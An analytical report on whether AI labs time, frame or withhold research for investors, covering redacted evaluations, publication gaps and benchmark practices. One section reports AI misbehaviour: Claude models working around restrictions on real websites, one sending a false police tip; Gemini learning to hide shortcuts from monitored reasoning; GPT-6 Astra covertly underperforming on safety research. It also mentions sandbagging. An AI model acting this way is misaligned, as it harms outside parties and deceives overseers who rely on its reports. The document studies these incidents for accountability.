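OpenAI's benchmark scores had already caused an argument that week. Forlini compared versions of the results for OpenAI's new Astra model and found that the company had changed them several times within hours of the launch, in some cases replacing scores with better ones for Astra or worse ones for Anthropic's models. OpenAI called the changes routine and said that some of Astra's scores had gone down. Benchmark scores, unlike a proof, depend on many choices about which tests to run and when to stop.

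### Anthropic's proofs after its IPO

Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography on 30 November 2026, 11 days after its shares began trading. Lattice cryptography hides information in geometric problems that should be hard even for quantum computers. NIST has based two standards on it, ML-KEM for agreeing secret keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures. One paper presents a new method, found by an internal version of Claude, for attacking these problems with a quantum computer. The other three support the security of some lattice systems.

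Brumfiel (2026), in *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, reported that the attack might never be usable. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of outside cryptographers, explains why. Against today's standards, the new attack needs vastly more computing than the best older attacks, which already need far more than anyone has. The new attack is important because of how the computing it needs would grow if the standards used larger keys.

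An attack can be a major advance and still have no practical use. Suppose, using invented numbers, that for keys of size *n* the old attack takes 2 to the power 0.3*n* steps and the new one takes 2 to the power 20 × (log₂ *n*)². For keys of size 1,024, the old attack needs 2³⁰⁷ steps, already more than the roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms in the observable universe, and the new one needs far more, 2²⁰⁰⁰. For keys of size 32,768, the old attack needs 2⁹⁸³⁰ steps and the new one 2⁴⁵⁰⁰. The new attack is faster only at sizes where neither is possible. But it shows that making keys longer adds less security than cryptographers had believed, and someone may find a way to reduce the factor of 20.

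CIRG expects the attack to improve but doesn't know whether it will ever threaten real systems. The panel recommended continuing the move to the new standards, using their highest practical security levels and developing alternatives based on other mathematics. It also considered Anthropic's failure to find a better attack on lattices without special structure to be meaningful evidence that those lattices are secure.

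Anthropic said that its quantum research posed no real-world risk to present security, according to Otto (2026) in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*. Other people exaggerated the danger. Rumours had circulated for two weeks, including false claims that AI had broken RSA, an older and widely used form of encryption, according to Martin (2026) in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*.

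Two days later, Anthropic released a five-page paper, signed by Claude, on the invariant subspace problem. The problem is whether every bounded linear operation on vectors in an infinite-dimensional space maps some smaller, closed part of the space, containing more than just the zero vector, into itself. Claude constructed an operation that doesn't, so the answer is no. Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and computer proof checkers accepted a formal version, according to *Matemáticas y sus fronteras*. The counterexample is correct and answers a question that had been open for decades.

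Anthropic gave the lattice papers to several cryptographers on 16 November, two days before it set the IPO price, but did not publish them while it was selling shares. A company that cared only about the price would have wanted investors to see the results then, so the timing does not fit well with the idea that Anthropic used them to sell its shares. It may have waited because the cryptographers needed time, or because its lawyers preferred silence during the sale, when publicity rules are strictest.

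But the rumours began around the time Anthropic shared the papers, and the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi posted that he had seen a "very significant" result. Some investors may therefore have known that something was coming. There is no evidence that Anthropic spread the rumours.

Anthropic also had a financial interest in good news after the IPO. Its shares had fallen below the IPO price on 24 November, and it will probably need to sell more shares to pay for its computing commitments. Publication after the IPO is therefore evidence against a motive to raise the offer price, but it gives little evidence either way about a general wish to please shareholders.

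Governments can also influence when labs announce research. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that the two labs had separately found other cryptographic weaknesses, which they have not published, and had consulted the US government closely about what to disclose and when. Johnson (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that the statement also said there was no immediate threat to the public and urged a faster move to the new standards. An outsider who saw only the dates could easily assume that a company had timed an announcement for publicity when a government had requested the timing.

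### How a true result can serve investors

Mathematicians checked the papers and found that the Erdős post was false. The Navier–Stokes proof, the lattice papers and the invariant subspace counterexample are correct, but they could still have raised what investors were willing to pay. Since there is no error to find, any evidence that the lab publicised them for financial reasons would have to come from what it selected, how it framed the results and when it published.

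Anthropic presented research to investors in the roadshow video on its IPO website. "Frontier and safety research" was the fourth of the video's 11 chapters, well ahead of the chapter on the company's finances. This is better evidence than any coincidence of dates, because Anthropic chose to show research to people deciding whether to buy its shares. Including it was also proper, since research determines what Anthropic will be able to sell in future, and investors would have good reason to complain if the video left it out.

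How a lab frames a result can matter more than the result itself. OpenAI presented its proof as evidence of a new period of AI progress, which is a larger claim than the theorem and one that Lean can't check. The theorem is some evidence for that claim, since no earlier model had done anything comparable, but it doesn't show that the model will write better software or that customers will pay for it.

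### Why five cases cannot establish a motive

These announcements are a biased sample, because people remember them for being striking or because somebody complained. The sample would omit a dull paper that a lab published a week before a funding round, as well as a spectacular one that appeared when nobody was raising money.

Their dates don't form a consistent pattern either.

| Announcement | Nearest known fundraising event | Gap |
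|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and Erdős problems | OpenAI staff share sale, October 2025 | About two weeks *after* the sale |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic funding round, May 2026 | About three to eight weeks *before* the round |
| Anthropic's essay on self-improving AI | Its confidential draft prospectus, 1 June 2026 | Within about a week *after* the filing, but months before the sale |
| Navier–Stokes | OpenAI's listing, planned for 2027 | At least three and a half months *before* |
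| Lattice papers and invariant subspace | First day of trading in Anthropic's shares, 19 November 2026 | 11 and 13 days *after* |

A critic who can count days before or after any financial event will nearly always find one close to an announcement. Suppose a lab has four such events a year, evenly spaced, and the critic treats any announcement within 30 days of one as suspicious. Those periods cover 244 of the year's 365 days, so about two-thirds of announcements would qualify even if the lab ignored its finances when timing them. Five announcements made on random dates would all qualify about 13% of the time.

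A full dated record would remove much of this freedom. Researchers would first decide which fundraising events and which announcements count, such as every research paper and model release on a lab's website, and then collect all of them, including the boring ones.

Suppose a lab makes 120 announcements in two years and sells shares four times. The 30 days before each sale add up to 120 of the 730 days, so about 20 announcements should fall in them by chance. A count of 20 would therefore give no sign that the lab timed announcements around its share sales. If the count were 35, the lab would have made announcements about twice as often in those periods as at other times. Chance alone would rarely produce 35, although labs often release several things together, which makes large counts somewhat more likely than if each announcement were independent.

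Even then, the lab might have sold shares because its research was going well. Lang and Lundholm had the same difficulty with companies that disclosed more before they sold shares. Recording when a lab obtained each result, as well as when it published it, would help. A lab that usually publishes within a month, but holds a good result for three months until just before a funding round, is much harder to excuse than one that is having a good year. Outsiders know that Anthropic had the results in the lattice papers by 16 November, but not when it obtained them. According to the dates OpenAI published, it announced the Navier–Stokes proof only three days after finishing it.

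The record should also include what each lab claimed at the time and any later correction. Researchers could then check whether labs overstate results more often when they need money, which would be a more serious finding than a cluster of true announcements. Researchers would still need emails, minutes or testimony to learn why a lab chose a particular date for an announcement.

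## What AI labs leave unpublished, and the unfavourable results they publish

A lab's announcements leave out the results it decided not to announce, so outsiders have to look for gaps in what it published, or for an occasional leak or redaction notice.

### Which subjects labs write about

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, dated January 2020 to March 2025, from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six leading US universities. With the help of an OpenAI model, they used titles and abstracts to identify 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sorted them into eight categories. Company researchers concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, while the universities did most of the research on ethics and bias.

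Strauss and colleagues also searched for keywords about risks that matter once customers are using a model. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers matched. They count a paper with half its authors at a company as half a company paper. The last two columns below divide those counts by the 1,527 company papers and 3,578 university papers in the adjusted sample.

| Subject | Company papers | University papers | Per 1,000 company papers | Per 1,000 university papers |
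|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Advertising, marketing and hiring | 5 | 16 | 3 | 4 |
| Persuasion, flattery, addictive features and cheating on tasks | 6 | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| Audits and disclosure standards | 7 | 15 | 5 | 4 |
| Misinformation and spam | 8 | 53 | 5 | 15 |
| Medicine | 9 | 53 | 6 | 15 |
| Finance | 9 | 36 | 6 | 10 |
| Hallucinations and coding errors | 24 | 28 | 16 | 8 |

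Strauss and colleagues attribute these gaps to commercial incentives and to many researchers' greater interest in catastrophic risks. The publication rates only partly support the commercial explanation. Hallucinations and coding errors are embarrassing for a company that sells AI models, yet companies wrote about them at twice the universities' rate. Companies wrote much less than universities about medicine, but that may be because universities have medical schools. Companies have good reason to fear lawsuits over copyright and addictive features, but universities published hardly anything on those topics either.

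The study also left out system cards, the documents that labs publish alongside new models. Labs report many of their unfavourable test results there, so the study's counts probably make labs look more secretive than they are.

AI labs published fewer papers in 2024 than in 2023, with the steepest fall at Google DeepMind. In April 2025 Heikkilä and Morris reported in the *Financial Times* that DeepMind had begun delaying "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months. One employee told them that DeepMind had blocked a paper showing that Google's Gemini was less capable or less safe than rival models. The employee said DeepMind had also blocked a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT because publishing it might look hostile.

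One would expect a six-month delay from a company protecting its methods from competitors. The blocked Gemini paper is more troubling, though the account comes from one anonymous employee. Either way, Alphabet funds DeepMind, so DeepMind had no funding round of its own to protect.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a broader measure of openness by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, scores AI developers on how much they disclose about their models. The average score also fell, from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the fall comes from the new questions and companies added in the 2025 edition.

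### Benchmark scores as marketing

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 100 publications that criticise AI benchmarks. Several describe high scores as marketing aimed at customers and investors. That seems right about how companies use benchmarks, but it doesn't measure how investors respond to them.

The review has firmer evidence that outsiders often can't check the scores. One study it covers found that only four of 24 leading language model benchmarks came with the scripts needed to reproduce the results, and at most ten had repeated their tests or reported statistical significance. Another found that the developers of only 9 out of 30 models had reported how far the test questions overlapped with the training data, which matters because a model can memorise answers. In 2023 GPT-4 regularly solved easy programming problems published before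 September 2021 and failed every one published later.

Small changes in the wording of a question can noticeably change a model's score. A lab can therefore try several set-ups and publish only the best result, and readers won't know how many others there were.

Eriksson and colleagues also discuss sandbagging, in which a developer makes a model look less capable than it is, for example to avoid safety regulation. A lab may therefore want its models to look capable to investors but less capable to regulators.

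### What tobacco and social-media companies did

Companies in other industries have hidden research that threatened their sales. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes how tobacco and asbestos companies concealed evidence of harm for decades. Exxon produced accurate forecasts of global warming in the late 1970s and didn't disclose them.

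Social-media companies are a closer parallel because they collect evidence about their users as part of running the product. Frances Haugen, a former Meta employee, leaked documents showing that the company had studied Instagram's harmful effects on teenagers' mental health. Four other Meta employees later told the US Congress that the company had deleted or edited evidence about children using its virtual-reality products. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect children's privacy.

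Meta published studies suggesting that Facebook helps people through grief, improves well-being and increases voter turnout. Bak-Coleman and colleagues accept that each finding may be true, but argue that readers can be misled when they see only the favourable ones.

The choice of statistical test can also determine whether a result counts as real. One Meta study of well-being counted a benefit as real if chance alone would produce an effect that large less than 10% of the time. A later study of the 2020 US election found that leaving the platform reduced votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%. Chance alone would produce an effect that large 1.5% of the time, but correcting for the number of outcomes tested raised the figure to 7.6%. This was above the usual 5% limit, so the researchers treated the effect as not significant. The correction was reasonable, but the result would have counted as real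 under the 10% limit that Meta had applied to benefits.

The comparison with tobacco is limited because several AI labs' leaders have said their products might kill everyone, and no cigarette company said that about cigarettes. If labs do hide research as tobacco companies did, it is more likely to be about ordinary harms that could drive away customers or bring regulation soon, such as emotional dependence on chatbots or job losses.

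In December 2025 *Wired* reported claims by four people that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on AI's economic harms. Tom Cunningham, an economist who had left that September, wrote in a parting message that the team was torn between rigorous analysis and acting as OpenAI's advocacy arm. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff afterwards that the company should build solutions as well as publish research on hard subjects. OpenAI said its economists do rigorous work, including on where AI may cause disruption. Nobody has produced a finished paper that OpenAI suppressed, so the dispute could equally be about which questions its economists were free to study.

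### The evidence Anthropic redacted

The best-documented case of withholding comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. In 2026 Anthropic let METR's staff study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They interviewed employees and saw internal forecasts, data on training and computing, and test scores of unreleased models.

METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range of uncertainty as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it made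 the redactions to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers."

A UK House of Commons committee then asked Anthropic about the basis for the redactions. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the information was also highly commercially sensitive and declined to give it to the committee. White accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify.

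Anthropic's explanation is plausible, because a rival could learn a lot from knowing which parts of the research AI had sped up and how much computing each part used. The redactions also don't look like an attempt to raise the share price. METR published on 5 November, 13 days before Anthropic priced its IPO, and many investors would have welcomed detailed evidence of rapid progress. But METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so it may also include disappointing results.

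An earlier document, Anthropic's public risk report from August, is harder to explain by competition. It described the speed-up from AI as substantial but still less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said a figure above 2 was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

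The public sentence accurately stated Anthropic's best guess but left out how close that guess was to 2, a detail that would hardly have helped a rival build a better model. Anthropic had another reason for caution, because under its safety policy a large enough speed-up is a warning sign. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its early-warning threshold. If Anthropic shaded the wording at all, it made its progress look slower, whereas a company trying to excite investors would want its progress to look faster.

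### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Outside evaluators rely partly on employees willing to talk to them. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) includes both sides' accounts.

OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust." It said an investigation found that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." It didn't describe what they had disclosed.

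Korbak says OpenAI told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. He says that talking to METR was his job and that OpenAI gave him no further details. According to the researchers' letter, Balesni was working with other companies on ways to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

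Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work. Without the investigation's findings, outsiders can't tell how serious the breach was or whether OpenAI would have punished it as severely in another department. METR's report on the break-in had already come out in late August, so the dismissals did not suppress it, but they could affect later reports. The three researchers fear that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals has discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety. That could happen even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct.

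### Bad news that labs published themselves

AI companies used to say less about their models' failures. In February 2023, Microsoft's new Bing Chat threatened some of its users. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) notes that Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had caused it. In autumn 2026, three labs published damaging findings about their own models within four weeks.

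On 9 October Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

In one of these cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website in July. The site marked the tip as spam. Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable," according to Fortune. Some of that time passed before Anthropic noticed the tip, so the delay may reflect poor monitoring more than concealment.

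Four days later, Google described a mistake in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. During one training run, it had accidentally subjected the model's written reasoning to a penalty for taking shortcuts. This partly taught the model not to mention the shortcuts it took. It mentioned shortcuts 61% less often, which looked like an improvement, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

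*Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, which OpenAI published on 4 November, probably contains the most damaging finding, that the company's GPT-6 Astra model sometimes did worse work on safety research without saying so. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of graded items when OpenAI presented the work as safety research and about 16% when OpenAI presented it as making models more capable. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this, and the company could not find the exact cause.

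These findings rule out the simplest version of the pressure hypothesis, that labs dependent on investors hide everything unflattering. A more moderate version is that labs hide bad news when disclosing it would hurt them and outsiders are unlikely to find out.

| Finding | Could outsiders have discovered it? | Likely cost of publishing it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: actions on real websites | Yes, the owners of the websites could | Official scrutiny shortly before an IPO |
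| Google: training error that hid shortcuts | Hardly, without a leak | Small, because Google used it to support its policy of not penalising written reasoning |
| OpenAI: worse work on safety research | Possibly, by giving the released model matched tasks | Customers may wonder what else the model quietly does badly |

Anthropic's report is the weakest evidence of candour for its own sake. Website owners might have gone public first, and Anthropic was about to publish a prospectus in which it could not safely describe such incidents as hypothetical. Google was the freest to stay silent, but the story made its current practice look wise. OpenAI's report is the strongest evidence against the hypothesis. Staff had seen the model abandon working solutions, so the story might have leaked, but OpenAI also measured the problem carefully and published the numbers.

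Even so, a lab can gain from publishing its failures. Safety researchers may prefer to work there, regulators may trust it more, and its good news becomes easier to believe. These all benefit investors, so a lab can have a financial reason to be candid. A more convincing test would be a result that outsiders could not have found and that clearly threatened sales. If a lab discovered that its largest customers saved no money by using its model, and published this a month before a share sale, that would be strong evidence against the pressure hypothesis. None of the three findings would do a lab that much commercial harm.

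### The missing denominator

Suppose an AI lab publishes nine unfavourable results in a year. Those could be 90% of its unfavourable results, if it had ten, or 10%, if it had 90. Outsiders can't measure the lab's candour from its papers alone, because only the lab knows the total.

Researchers have occasionally obtained such a total. Turner, Matthews and colleagues did so in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), because drug companies had to register their trials with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA had records of 74 trials:

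| The FDA's judgement | Trials | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

Of the 51 antidepressant trials published in journals, 48 (94%) appeared positive. The true share across all trials, published and unpublished, was 51%. The drugs were still better than a placebo on average, but the published trials exaggerated the benefit. Nobody can do the same calculation for AI labs, and the result can't be inferred from the antidepressant figures.

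A partial example of unpublished results comes from the leaderboard Chatbot Arena, which ranks AI models by asking people which of two anonymous answers they prefer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models there before releasing Llama 4. The leaderboard's operators disputed parts of the study. Even so, if 27 equally good versions each receive a score with a typical random error of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. Readers who know that 27 versions were tested can allow for this.

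Evaluators' reports can also omit the number of companies that started an evaluation. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot study behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Any participant could withdraw without public disclosure until it approved the use of its private information, so readers can't tell whether another company started and withdrew.

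### Registering studies in advance

Registration would supply the denominator directly. A lab would record each study before running it, and anyone could later check which ones never appeared.

Meta's experience shows how a company can weaken preregistration. Meta and a group of academics registered their plans for studying the 2020 election in advance, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that one of the resulting papers disclosed three dozen departures from its plan. It later emerged that Meta had also introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content, which reduced the amount of it during the study. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to fitting air filters to a factory only while inspectors measure its pollution. A company that already holds the data can also look at the results first and register only the studies that will turn out well.

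Drug companies couldn't easily avoid registration because they needed the FDA's approval to sell their drugs. Scientific journals have less power over AI labs, which can post papers on their own websites. Registering everything would also be impractical, since a lab may run thousands of small experiments and a public list would show rivals what it was working on. It would be more realistic to register only the tests a lab uses to argue that a model is safe to release, in a confidential log like the one Ding proposed. An auditor could then publish the number of tests and failures without revealing any methods.

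### Giving evaluators access

Evaluators have already caught problems that readers of the public documents would probably have missed. METR (2026) judged in May that Anthropic's February report on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. One weakness was a staff survey with too few respondents and poorly framed questions. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR thought that the company had generally represented the evidence clearly in an earlier report on the risk that Claude might sabotage Anthropic's work. That judgement is more credible because METR had read the unredacted version.

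The terms of access for outside evaluators have improved. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it redacted nothing and they didn't change their conclusions. For the November assessment, Anthropic could redact confidential information, but METR could disclose that it had been redacted and say whether the findings depended on it. Anthropic also said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate.

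An evaluator that owns no shares in an AI company may still need its goodwill. METR admitted that its need for good working relationships affected how hard it resisted redactions in the pilot study. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried to avoid inviting comparisons between companies. METR still stands by its conclusions. These compromises are reasonable for one study, but if every evaluator makes them, the public will hear less about which lab is worst.

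Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, makes a more basic objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Financial auditors can check accounts against settled rules, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control. Cotra thinks the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgement, so the evidence should be public. Anthropic's redactions in November illustrate the difficulty. METR's conclusion is much better than nothing, but other scientists can't look for mistakes in evidence they haven't seen.

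A legislature could demand the evidence. Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic. The UK committee only made a request, and it received a one-page refusal.

### Making incident reports compulsory

Mandatory reporting would remove some of a lab's discretion over whether to disclose accidents. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, for example, requires companies to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it. A company with poor monitoring could therefore take two months to notice an incident and still report on time. The definition is also narrow and mostly concerns deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so a false tip in a police spam folder would probably not qualify.

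Strauss and colleagues would go further and give approved researchers access to records of how models behave in use, with users' identities protected. They compare this to the reports of suspicious transactions that US banks must file. The law protects banks from being sued over those reports, and similar protection would make labs more willing to share detailed logs that could otherwise be used against them in court. Researchers could also find incidents that the lab had missed.

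Incident-reporting rules would not cover disappointing research. If a lab finds that its model is no better than a free one, or that a promising method doesn't work, it has no accident to report. OpenAI could probably have withheld its 10% and 16% figures without breaking such a rule, because the gap appeared in its own tests and harmed nobody outside the company.
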